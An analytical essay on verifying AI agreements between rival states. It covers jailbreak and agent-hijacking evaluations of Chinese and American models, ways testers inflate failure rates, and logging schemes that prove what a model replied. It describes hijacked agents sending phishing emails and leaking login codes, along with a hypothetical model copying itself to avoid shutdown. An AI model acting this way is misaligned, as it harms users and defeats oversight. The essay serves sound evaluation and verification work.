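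The American charge was very probably true. NATO endorsed it in December 2018, and the Dutch government said it had confirmed the violation independently. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Russia had fired 9M729s at Ukraine and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. The report fits what the Americans had alleged for years, though the distance came from a Ukrainian military source with an interest in the claim, and Russia could have modified the missile since 2019.

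The charge was also an excuse if the United States would have left the treaty anyway. In 2011, three years before the public charge against Russia, John Bolton argued in the Wall Street Journal that the treaty was harming America because countries such as China were free to build the banned missiles. Bolton was Trump's national security adviser when Trump decided to leave. Trump mentioned China as well as Russia when he announced in October 2018 that he would withdraw. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019, and the next day Defense Secretary Mark Esper said he wanted to place such missiles in Asia.

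However, the United States stayed in the treaty for more than four years after accusing Russia. In December 2018 it gave Russia 60 days to comply, and in February 2019 it gave the six months' notice that the treaty required for withdrawal. Barack Obama's administration had made the same charge and stayed, which suggests that it mainly wanted Russia to comply. Some of Trump's officials already favoured withdrawal, and the charge also gave them a welcome justification. These motives had no bearing on whether the missile's range violated the treaty. Because the United States left by a procedure that the treaty allowed, the charge was an excuse for leaving rather than for a violation.

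### Russia's counter-charges

Russia responded with three main charges. The first was about the target rockets in US missile defence tests. These rockets did fly like banned missiles, but the treaty allowed both sides to launch boosters for research on objects other than the boosters themselves. The conditions included a limit of 35 launchers, and the United States said its targets met them. Russia had publicly complained about the targets by 2010, so it did not invent this charge to answer the one about the 9M729.

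Russia also said that American armed drones were illegal cruise missiles. The treaty's definition covered unmanned vehicles that fly mostly by aerodynamic lift and deliver a weapon, which describes an armed drone quite well. The United States replied that a drone takes off from a runway and comes back, while the negotiators had meant missiles that fly one way. The ambiguity was real, because armed drones barely existed in 1987. But Russia was developing its own armed drones, which its reading would also have made illegal.

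The charge about the Mk 41 launcher was the strongest. American warships use it to fire several kinds of missile, including Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States had also installed it on land, at a missile-defence site in Romania, and was building a similar site in Poland. Russia argued that a launcher able to fire Tomahawks at sea could fire them on land. The United States answered that the land version lacked the necessary software and equipment and that nobody had ever tested it with a banned missile.

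On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a version of the Tomahawk from a Mk 41 launcher on an island off California, and the missile flew more than 500 kilometres. The Pentagon said the system was different from the one in Romania. The test showed that a Mk 41 on land could launch a cruise missile, so Russia's technical worry was more reasonable than Washington had admitted. It didn't prove that the Romanian launchers could have done so without changes, or that the United States had broken the treaty while it was in force.

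Russia used these charges to make both sides look equally guilty. It did not say that they entitled it to deploy the 9M729, because it denied that the missile was illegal. The charges were no defence, because illegal Mk 41 launchers would not have made the 9M729 legal. But Russia's violation doesn't show that its complaint about the launchers was insincere.

The later history of the Mk 41 charge also shows that an excuse can become leverage. In 2020 Russia proposed mutual inspections of the launchers and of 9M729s in its Baltic territory of Kaliningrad. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States offered to let Russia confirm that there were no Tomahawks at the sites in Romania and Poland, in return for similar access to Russian bases. Both governments were now treating the charge as something inspectors could help settle. If they had agreed on such visits before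 2019, Russia would have found it harder to keep using the charge.

### When one side of an AI agreement resumes barred work

AI agreements are likely to produce many disputes like the one over the Mk 41. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) uses the INF Treaty as a case study and argues that the civilian and military uses of large AI models are hard to tell apart. For example, a model trained to help with medical diagnosis could be adapted to sort battlefield casualties. Its owner can also switch it between the two uses cheaply.

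Suppose an agreement forbids two states from training models to carry out cyberattacks without human direction. State A's testers report that State B's newest model broke into a simulated power station by itself. State A announces that State B has broken the agreement and resumes its own forbidden training.

Even if the report is accurate, B may not have broken the agreement. The model may have learned to attack the power station from ordinary programming data, without anyone training it to do so. If B did break the agreement, A's response may still be disproportionate. A may also have planned to resume the work whatever its testers found.

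A's preparations are useful evidence on this last point. Assembling the chips, data and staff for a large training run can take months. If A starts one a week after the report, it must have begun preparing before it had the finding. This doesn't prove that the finding is false or that A hoped for it. A careful government may prepare for the other side to cheat without wanting it to. For example, the United States was funding research on a ground-launched missile well before the INF Treaty ended, and the treaty allowed research that stopped short of flight tests.

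An excuse is much easier to find with AI than it was under the INF Treaty. Russia had to decide to build the 9M729 missile, but almost any model will fail if attacked often enough. An agreement that treats every jailbreak as a violation would let either side leave whenever it liked. The agreement could reduce this problem by defining a violation as a failure rate above a stated limit, or as something the developer did, such as training a model for attacks.

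A's response to a repair is another test of its motive. Suppose B repairs the flaw within a week and invites A's testers to try again. If A was worried about the flaw, it should accept the invitation and stop its own work once the repair holds. If A wants leverage, it may accept the repair only if B also makes a concession on tariffs. If A wants an excuse, it needs a complaint that no repair can resolve, such as a claim that B planted the flaw deliberately. Third parties should therefore be suspicious if A switches from "the model did this" to "the developer meant it to" right after a successful repair, unless A produces new evidence of intent.

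This test works less well for open-weight models. B can publish a repaired version, but it can't recall copies people have already downloaded, so A can truthfully say the flawed model is still in use. Because Chinese developers publish the weights of more of their leading models, China would be more exposed to this kind of excuse than the United States.

B also has to offer a real test. A staged demonstration in which its engineers show the model refusing twenty dangerous requests would prove as little as Russia's display of its missile container. A's testers need to choose the requests themselves and know which version of the model is answering.

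The host can also accuse the visiting testers of distillation as an excuse to cut off their access. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs of distillation that include round-the-clock use, new accounts that quickly reach their limits, and coordinated activity across accounts. A red team running automated attacks could easily show all of these. The advisory suggests that companies move suspected distillers to a less capable model without telling them. If a host did this to a red team, the testers would unknowingly report on the wrong model, and the host could then dismiss their findings because nobody could replicate them on the model they were supposed to test. An agreement could prevent some of this by requiring the testers' accounts to be registered in advance and forbidding the host to switch models on them.

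Even if A's charge later proves false, the training it excused is hard to undo. A can stop a run, but it may keep the model and will keep what its engineers learned. Penalties for false charges would deter A only if they outweighed the value of that head start. A better protection is to make A wait to resume training until others have had time to rerun the test. If the charge is true, B may pull ahead while A waits, but B's gain should be small when the model is open-weight, because outsiders can rerun an attack within days.

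## How a real failure is exaggerated without a false statement

Rerunning an attack can expose a fabricated failure, but it is less useful against a tester who describes a real failure in the most alarming way the facts allow, because the rerun will confirm the tester's numbers. The tester chose how many attempts to make, which attack to report, what to count as harmful and which other model to use for comparison. Each choice can make the failure look several times worse, even if the tester describes all of them accurately.

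American evaluations of Chinese models are the best-documented examples. Nobody has shown that any of the results were fabricated, and the testers disclosed enough for outsiders to debate their methods.

### The 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025 CAISI, the American testing office, published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The office used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Some were public, and it had built the others privately with universities and other federal agencies.

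The main security results concerned R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. When the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American reference models responded to 8%. The testers also tried agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or file that an agent reads while working for someone else. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average "12 times more likely" than American frontier models to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details.

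Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in the announcement that "American AI dominates" and that the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The technical report claimed less. According to MeriTalk, it stated that including a model did not mean it was better than any other, and that the measurements "are known to have methodological limitations". Lutnick's conclusion also went well beyond the testing, because his department had examined one company's models, which is no evidence about a French model and not much about another Chinese one.

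Others quickly put the results to political use. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes Representative Darin LaHood, who hoped the evaluation would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies called the Chinese models "Huawei on steroids". CAISI, the testing office, isn't neutral either, since its listed tasks include representing American interests abroad and helping to ensure American "dominance" of international AI standards.

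None of this makes the figures wrong, and an earlier test outside government gave broadly similar results. In January 2025, researchers from the American technology company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek's original R1. All 50 worked, compared with 26% on OpenAI's o1-preview, according to Fortune (2025). Cisco sells security products, so it has its own reasons to publish alarming results. Still, DeepSeek's models of that period were very probably easier to jailbreak than the leading American ones. The headline figures leave out the details needed to judge how much easier they were and how much that matters to a particular user.

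### Ratios without their base rates

If one model is 12 times as likely to fail as another, their failure rates might be 96% and 8%, or 1.2% and 0.1%. A buyer would probably reject a model that fails 96% of the time but might accept one that fails 1.2% of the time.

Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reported some of the rates behind the ratios. In the table, the jailbreak figures come from CAISI and the rest from Ticong:

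| What the model did | DeepSeek | American models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responded to malicious requests under a jailbreak | 94% | 8% | About 12 |
| Tried to send out two-factor login codes when hijacked | 37% | 4% | About 9 |
| Repeated misleading Communist Party narratives in Chinese | 12% | 2–3% | 4 to 6 |
| Repeated misleading Communist Party narratives in English | 5% | 2–3% | About 2 |

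For hijacking, the base rate makes the result look worse. An agent that tries to give away login codes in 37% of tests is unfit to handle a ministry's email, whatever the American figure is. A tester who wanted to play down the problem could use the same data to say that the American models resisted 96% of the time and DeepSeek 63%, so the American models were only about 1.5 times as likely to resist.

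The ratio makes the result for political narratives sound more dramatic than it is. The announcement said that DeepSeek's models echoed "four times as many" misleading narratives as the American ones. That fits the Chinese-language figures, but the ratio in English is about half as large. A foreign health ministry whose staff write in English would want to know that DeepSeek's rate in English was around 5%, on questions the testers had picked for their political sensitivity.

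A ratio's meaning can also change as people repeat it. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, states that cybercriminals are 11 times more likely to exploit DeepSeek than its competitors. The figure may come from a report by the security company Enkrypt AI. The Cloud Security Alliance publicised that report with the claim that DeepSeek-R1 was 11 times more likely to generate harmful content. If so, a test result about a model's answers became a claim about criminals' behaviour, which Enkrypt's tests could not have measured.

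Such mistakes don't always hurt the host. The American office found that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, which means DeepSeek's cost about 54% more. MeriTalk wrote that DeepSeek cost 35% more, which appears to be an honest mistake and favours DeepSeek.

### Choosing the comparison model

Hartford, a developer of open AI models, called the evaluation a "political hit piece" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He objected that the evaluation left out other open models, such as Meta's Llama and France's Mistral. If those were just as easy to jailbreak, the problem would lie with open models in general rather than with DeepSeek or China.

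This is a good question, but Hartford overlooked part of the answer. The evaluation included an American open-weight model, gpt-oss, which he called "hilariously easy to jailbreak". If gpt-oss had complied even half the time, the average for the four American models would have been at least 12.5%, not 8%. Either the testers' jailbreak seldom worked on gpt-oss, or they left it out of that average. A separate figure for gpt-oss in the announcement would have addressed much of Hartford's criticism.

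Hartford also complained that outsiders can't reproduce results from private benchmarks. He is right, but with public benchmarks, developers can train on the questions or report only the tests on which their models do well. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model performed about as well as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own suite, which included private tests, it performed about as well as a model released eight months earlier. CAISI said it had committed to the suite before seeing the results.

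His other main objection was that the evaluation blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, and running the downloaded model privately, which doesn't. That difference matters a great deal for spying, but running the model privately doesn't protect against hijacking, because the model can still obey instructions hidden in an email. Hartford makes "uncensored" models, which rarely refuse requests, so he has his own reason to give refusals less weight than the government does.

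A comparison can also be unequal because one model has an advantage that the testers didn't intend. In its DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI reported scores of 74% for GPT-5 and 40% for DeepSeek V3.1 on Cybench, a hacking benchmark. It later disclosed three instances in which GPT-5 solved Cybench tasks by finding answers online, and said it found none for DeepSeek's R1 models. Cybench has 40 tasks, so three wrongly credited tasks would explain at most 7.5 points of the 34-point gap. The disclosure slightly weakened an American success that Lutnick had celebrated, which is a reason to trust the testers more than his statement.

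### Comparing downloaded weights with a protected service

The office's later work was more careful. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (8 July 2026) examined an open-weight model from a Beijing company. The testers first reproduced the developer's own scores on two benchmarks to check that they had set the model up properly. They also used the developer's recommended settings and, for mathematics, its special prompt. Without that prompt, the scores were 5–10% lower. A rival that wants to find failures has little reason to take this trouble, because a badly configured model will usually do worse.

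GLM-5.2 seemed more resistant to hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models, and none of the public hijacking attacks the testers tried ever worked on it. But it answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did.

The testers ran GLM-5.2 on their own servers without adding filters, while the American models ran as public services with their developers' safeguards on. The comparison therefore can't separate the behaviour of the models from the effect of the filters. The office said so in an appendix, and warned that tests of the Chinese companies' own services might give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

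Whether this comparison is fair depends on the question. It is fair for a hospital choosing between running GLM-5.2 exactly as downloaded and paying for an American service, because those are the two options tested. It is also fair for asking which model a criminal could misuse more easily, though it may understate the danger, because a criminal can download GLM-5.2 without filters and even remove its tendency to refuse.

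The comparison is unfair if somebody uses it to claim that Z.ai trained its model less carefully than American companies trained theirs. To check that claim, a tester would have to remove the filters from both sides, or compare GLM-5.2 with an American open-weight model that also runs without filters. The hospital would also need a different test if it planned to use Z.ai's own service or add its own filter.

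The assessment also used two versions of the leading American services. The testers switched off the outer safeguards when they measured capabilities, to reduce refusals, and switched them on when they measured safety. Each choice suits its purpose, and the appendix explains both. But a reader who concludes that the American models are both more capable and safer may be combining results from two versions, only one of which the public can buy. A security researcher might find that the public version refuses some of the work on which the other version scored well.

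The short summary that CAISI (2026) published on 17 July is more cautious than the DeepSeek announcement. It calls the safeguard results "mixed", uses "probably" and "potentially", and warns that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards. No cabinet secretary comments in it on what the results mean for American dominance. The office may have become more careful, or officials may have wanted less publicity, since the White House had reportedly told the office in June to pause its public reports.

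### How 1% becomes 87%

When a tester makes many attempts at each request, the share of requests that succeed at least once can be much higher than the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose a rival's team makes 200 attempts at each of 100 dangerous requests, and every attempt has the same independent 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one attempt at a given request succeeds is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. The team can truthfully announce that it succeeded on 87% of the requests, and the host can truthfully reply that its model resisted 99% of the attempts.

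The better number depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can easily make 200, so 87% is the more realistic figure. If a service closes an account after five suspicious requests, the figure is about 5%. A tester that reports 87% for such a service should explain how an attacker could make 200 attempts.

The calculation also assumes that the successes are spread evenly. Suppose ten of the requests work 10% of the time and the other ninety never work. The average per attempt is still 1%, but only ten requests will ever work, however often the team tries. A third party therefore can't work out one figure from the other unless the tester publishes its results for each request.

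Real results often lie between these extremes. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that attacks on an agent using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 57% of the time on average across five tasks. After 25 attempts at each attack, the average rose to 80%. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, each attack would almost certainly have worked at least once, so some attacks must have been much harder than others. Another reason CAISI broke the average down by task is that making an agent send a harmless email matters far less than making it steal a user's files.

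Unequal numbers of attempts can make one result look better than another when it isn't. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from published jailbreak research unrelated to state rivalry. An earlier paper reported that its new method succeeded on 89% of requests, compared with 31% for an established method. But the new method had 392 attempts at each request, while the established method had one. With that many attempts, even a method that works on 1% of attempts will succeed on 98% of requests.

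They also sent 160 ordinary requests, with no jailbreak, to one of Meta's Llama 2 models 50 times each. The model complied at least once with 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model. The two studies graded answers differently, so the numbers aren't exactly comparable, but much of the jailbreak's apparent success may have come from repetition. A rival could exaggerate a foreign model's failures in the same way, by giving it 50 chances per request and its own model one.

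CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against all 13, but far more often against some than others. A rival state whose experts got the same results could therefore truthfully announce that they "broke" any of these models, including the most secure.

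### Choosing the attack after seeing the results

A tester can inflate a result by trying many attacks and reporting the best one. Suppose a team tries 30 jailbreaks on 30 requests each, and every jailbreak has a 10% chance of working on any request. Each should succeed about three times, but if the results are independent, the luckiest will succeed on between six and seven requests on average. The team can then report an attack with a success rate of about 22%, although the same attack would probably fall back to about 10% on new requests.

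The usual remedy is to choose the attack using one set of tests and measure it on another. CAISI did this when it tested GLM-5.2 and the other models against 31 public hijacking attacks. For malicious hacking requests, it also picked the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks for each model, but the assessment doesn't mention using a separate set of requests to choose them. Any inflation would have affected every model in the comparison, though perhaps not equally.

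Choosing the best attack for each model is reasonable, because a determined criminal would do the same, but it becomes misleading if the tester works harder on one model than on another. In the CAISI experiments on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. American and British red-teamers then designed new attacks for that model, and the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had held back for the final test.

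A rival's team could design new attacks for the host's model but try only old ones on a model from its own country. It might then report an attack success rate of 81% for the host's model and 11% for the other, even if the two models were identical. Its report could truthfully say that it had tested each model "with the strongest attack available", because nobody had designed a stronger one for its own country's model.

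The GLM-5.2 assessment avoided this by using an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. The testers plotted the best success rate against the number of attacks tried, so readers can see how much effort each model withstood. This is more informative than a single percentage, although that part of the assessment covered only one kind of malicious task.

The model that testers practise on also affects the result. According to CAISI, attacks that worked on the more secure models in the contest often worked on the less secure ones too, but the reverse was less likely. A team that develops its attacks on a less secure model at home and then tries them on a more secure foreign model may greatly underestimate how often the foreign model can fail, which would favour the host.

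### What the grader counts as harmful

A grader can miss real failures and can also mark harmless answers as failures. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the combined effect of these errors on the reported failure rate. If *a* is the true failure rate, *t* is the share of real failures the grader catches, and *f* is the share of harmless answers it marks as failures, the reported rate will on average be *ta* + *f*(1 − *a*).

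False alarms matter most when real failures are rare. Suppose a model really fails in 1% of attempts, and the grader catches 90% of the failures but wrongly marks 5% of the harmless answers as failures. The reported failure rate will be almost 6%, and about 85% of the reported failures will be harmless answers. Repeated attempts make this much worse. If a grader wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as failures, a model that never fails will appear to fail on 87% of requests after 200 attempts at each.

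Using the same grader for both countries' models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both fail half the time, and a grader judges 80% of each model's answers correctly. The measured failure rates are still 60% and 46%, because the grader wrongly flags more of the first model's answers and misses more of the second model's failures. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a similar case with real models, in which researchers' automatic graders often mistook a cautious way of answering, peculiar to Anthropic's Claude 2.1, for a harmful reply.

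The requests used in a test may not be dangerous. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly forbidden requests and found that it included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. They also checked ten requests on political activities against OpenAI's rules. Only one was a request that the model would clearly have broken the rules by answering, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. The study that created these requests had reported success rates above 80% for this category on two OpenAI models and treated this as a failure of the company's policy.

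A model can also comply with a truly dangerous request without providing anything useful. Souly and colleagues argued in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) that researchers often exaggerated their jailbreaks because their graders mainly checked whether the model had refused. Souly's team built a grader that also scored how specific and convincing an answer was. They found that jailbreaks that overcame a model's refusals tended to make its answers worse. They tested this partly on a model that rarely refused anything, so the drop in quality must have come from the jailbreak.

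The GLM-5.2 assessment found a similar effect two years later. The testers measured whether the model complied and how many relevant keywords its answers contained. On malicious hacking requests, the best jailbreak tended to reduce the amount of detail, which they would have missed if they had measured only compliance. But keywords don't prove that an answer is correct, and a long, confident and wrong answer about a virus would score as very detailed. CAISI states that its biology test assessed compliance and detail but not accuracy.

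The wording of the request can matter as much as the grading. GLM-5.2 refused most requests with a clearly malicious purpose, but it never refused on ten tasks to write a working exploit for a known software flaw without a stated bad intention. An accuser could report only that the model helped with exploits every time, and a defender could report only that it usually refused malicious hackers. The office reported both results and concluded that the safeguards depend heavily on whether a user admits to bad intentions.

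### Graders who know whose side they are on

Even honest experts may grade differently depending on who employs them. Murrie and colleagues tested this in a 2013 experiment, *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

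All the experts used the same two standard scales to score how dangerous the offenders were. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations, which means that, if the scores follow a normal distribution, the average prosecution expert scored that offender higher than about 80% of defence experts did. The difference was larger on the scale that left more room for personal judgment.

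As *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* explains, most earlier evidence came from actual cases, in which lawyers may have picked experts who already agreed with them. Murrie and colleagues assigned the sides themselves in their experiment, so the experts' belief about who was paying must have caused the difference. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* suggests some likely reasons, including a feeling of belonging to a team and a habit of giving more weight to evidence that helps that team.

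Telling experts to be objective may not help much. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* reports that forensic evaluators notice bias in their colleagues more readily than in themselves, and that many believe willpower can correct bias.

Nobody knows how large this effect would be among AI red-teamers. It could be larger than in the experiment, because a government tester has a career and a country at stake rather than a few days' pay. It could be smaller if the grading rules are precise, because loyalty has less influence on checking a record of whether a simulated agent sent an email than on judging whether two paragraphs about nerve agents are "dangerous".

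AI graders have no employer to please, but they may still be biased. Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that models tend to favour their own outputs, so an American grader might score the American model it is based on too generously. A team can reduce both kinds of bias by hiding which model produced each answer. This works less well if the answers are in different languages or one model has a recognisable style.

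### Booz Allen's test of Chinese coding models

In May 2026 the American consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton tested whether AI models write less secure code for people who seem to work for the US government. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* describes more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. The testers invented users for the models, such as a developer at an American defence contractor, and the models wrote about 460,000 lines of code.

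In one test, each model built an administration tool, once for an unspecified user and once for an American government agency. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder produced about 130% more security flaws for the agency. MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro showed smaller increases, and Claude's code was more secure for the agency.

The 130% figure comes without a base rate, so it could mean an increase from 10 flaws to 23 or from 100 to 230. It is also the largest change among the four Chinese models, so luck may have contributed to it. If the invented user made no difference and each model were equally likely to get better or worse, at least three of the four would get worse 31% of the time. The size of Qwen3-Coder's change makes pure luck less likely, but a reader can't judge how much less without knowing how much the number of flaws varies when the same user asks twice.

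Mentioning a government agency might also change the code for innocent reasons. A model might add more login and record-keeping functions for an agency, for instance, which would leave more room for mistakes. Claude's improvement shows that the agency's name doesn't make every model worse. Naming another government's agency, such as Brazil's, would help show whether Qwen3-Coder reacted to the United States or to governments in general.

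Booz Allen described its findings fairly carefully. It called the results a snapshot from a single experiment and said its evidence did not show backdoors or deliberate sabotage. It also reported that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five models, lower than Claude's.

Booz Allen recommended that the US government block Chinese models by default from government and critical infrastructure, including the model that did best in its own test. The 130% figure doesn't support banning Kimi K2.5. There may be other good reasons to ban Chinese models, such as Chinese laws that control what models may say. MiniMax M2.5, for example, repeatedly refused to check the code of an American weapons system for security flaws. Booz Allen sells AI evaluation services and technology work to the government, so it could benefit commercially if agencies worried more about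 foreign models.

### Scenarios designed to produce a failure

An invented user is a mild example of a contrived scenario. A tester can go much further by building a story that makes a failure likely, then describing the failure without the story.

*Lessons from a Chimp* compares research on AI "scheming", the secret pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that the ape researchers relied too much on anecdotes, attributed human traits to the animals too readily and lacked a strong theory. They warn AI researchers against the same mistakes. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models itself, so they can't easily be accused of wanting to protect AI companies from scrutiny.

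A true report can mislead when the explanation attached to it is exaggerated, as a case from ape language research shows. The chimpanzee Washoe once made the signs for "water" and "bird" near a swan, and some people took this to mean she had invented a new name. Critics later pointed out that she might have made one sign for the water and another for the bird.

Suppose a rival's team tells a model that its operators will shut it down in an hour, gives it an urgent task that it can finish only by staying on, and leaves it a way to copy itself to another computer. In one run, the model copies itself, and the team reports that the host's model "escaped to avoid being shut down". The model did copy itself, but it may have been trying to finish the task, or continuing the kind of story that the prompt suggested. The team could test this by removing the shutdown from the prompt. If the model copies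 itself just as often, the wish to avoid a shutdown is a poor explanation.

If the team wrote 40 stories and the model copied itself in only one, the report should give the results for all 40. The host could reasonably ask for the other 39 transcripts and the instructions the model received in each.

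## Forged transcripts and proof of what a model said

Even if the tester hands over all 40 transcripts, the host can deny that its model wrote them, because anyone can type a transcript. The dispute over Claude Code was simpler in this respect because copies of the program carried Anthropic's digital signature and anyone could run them. A reply from a closed AI service normally has no such signature.

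A tester can cheat by inventing a reply or editing a real one. Small edits may be enough, such as deleting the line of the prompt that asked for a scene in a novel, or the model's warning that the recipe was fictional. A host can cheat by denying a reply that its model gave. It can fix the model overnight, invite journalists to try the prompt, and present the refusals they get as proof that the tester lied. It can also route the tester's account to a more cautious model than the one it sells to the public.

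Forging a transcript takes minutes, so a host can plausibly call a genuine one a forgery. A host can also easily hide repairs to a closed model, so a forger whose attack fails for everyone else can plausibly say that the host has repaired it. If hosts quietly repaired 90% of real failures before anyone else could try them, 90% of genuine findings would fail to replicate, compared with 100% of forged ones. A failed replication would then do very little to help a third party distinguish genuine findings from forgeries.

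The scientists who investigated the germ-warfare charge in Korea had to rely on samples that the accusers had collected. In an AI test, the two sides can agree beforehand to keep records that neither can alter alone.

### The record of a test

An agreement could require five steps:

1. Before the test, the host calculates a hash of the model's weights and gives this short code to the tester and a third party. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody can work out the weights from it.
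2. For every attempt, both sides record the full input, the settings and the random seed, which is the number from which the software derives its random choices of words.
3. The host's system signs each input and reply together, using a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but only someone with the secret key can produce it.
4. Both sides keep a complete log and exchange hashes of their logs every evening.
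5. If they disagree about a reply, someone re-runs the recorded input on the weights that match the host's original hash.

The hash of the weights stops the host from repairing the model and then passing off the repaired version as the one the tester attacked. The host should also provide hashes of its filters and standing instructions, because changing either can change the reply. But a hash only fixes which files the host must produce later. It doesn't prove that the host used those files to answer the tester's requests.

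The signatures stop the tester from inventing replies and the host from disowning real ones. *AEX* (2026) proposes that existing AI services sign both the request and the complete output, and describes a prototype tested in simulation. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that a signed receipt is "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect". The objection holds for swapped models, since a host can sign a reply from any model. But a signature works well against a false denial, because it is the host's own admission that it sent those words. A third party still has to trust that nobody stole the host's key. The tester should also stop as soon as an unsigned reply arrives, or the host could sign the harmless replies and leave the worst ones unsigned.

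The evening hashes protect the log against later changes. If the tester edits a transcript from the third day of a month-long test, its log will no longer match the hash it handed over that evening. The log also includes unsuccessful attempts, so the tester can't hide that its 40 transcripts came from 10,000 attempts. However, the host gets a copy of every attack, which is a disadvantage for the tester.

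Neither side should choose the seed alone. Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply 30% of the time. A host that picks the seed after reading the request can try five seeds and send the first harmless reply. It will send a dangerous reply only if all five are dangerous, about 0.2% of the time. To prevent this, each side can pick a random number and give the other side a hash of it before the host sees the request. The two numbers together then determine the seed.

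### Why identical requests can get different replies

Models usually choose each word at random, in proportion to the probabilities they calculate. A tester can use the same seed to repeat the random choices, or set the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero so that the model always picks the most probable word. Even then, identical requests often get different replies.

The reason is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010. The chips that run AI models keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the result.

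A busy service processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. This can change the results slightly, which usually doesn't matter. But if two words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply may then differ too.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed in September 2025 that a model can answer the same request differently even at temperature zero. The company sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". In a red-team test, the replies might differ at the first word, with "I" beginning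 a refusal and "Sure" beginning a recipe. A tester could truthfully report the recipe, and a host could repeat the request, get the refusal and report that truthfully too.

After the company replaced the routines that depended on batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical, but the model ran more slowly. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reduced the average slowdown to about 34% and added a seed for each request, so that replies at higher temperatures could be repeated too. Its method did not yet support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token and include most of the leading models. *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a measurement in which the same software processed up to 52% less text per second, so a job would take about twice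 as long. That would be expensive for a commercial service but acceptable for a test that lasts a few days.

A third party may have different equipment from the host. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes routines that give identical results when the number of chips sharing a model changes. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical results across three generations of Nvidia chips, but only for a model's linear layers, which do much of the arithmetic.

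### Re-running a reply exactly

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a method that suits rival states better, in which the host records the conditions the model runs under instead of making the model insensitive to them. Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that a re-run matches the original to the last bit if the checker knows the type of chip, the exact weights, how the host divided the model among its chips, the software versions, and the batch size at each step. A service already has most of this information, and the batch size adds only one number per step.

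The main exception is software that adds up partial results in whatever order the chip's cores finish. Cankaya found this only in certain routines for models with heavily compressed weights. Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model that the American testing office has evaluated, was the only model in his tests whose output could not be reproduced exactly for this reason.

Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips, so a third party wouldn't need the same chips as the host. It exactly reproduced the calculations of a small Qwen model. It doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or chips from other makers, so it couldn't check a Chinese host that used Chinese chips.

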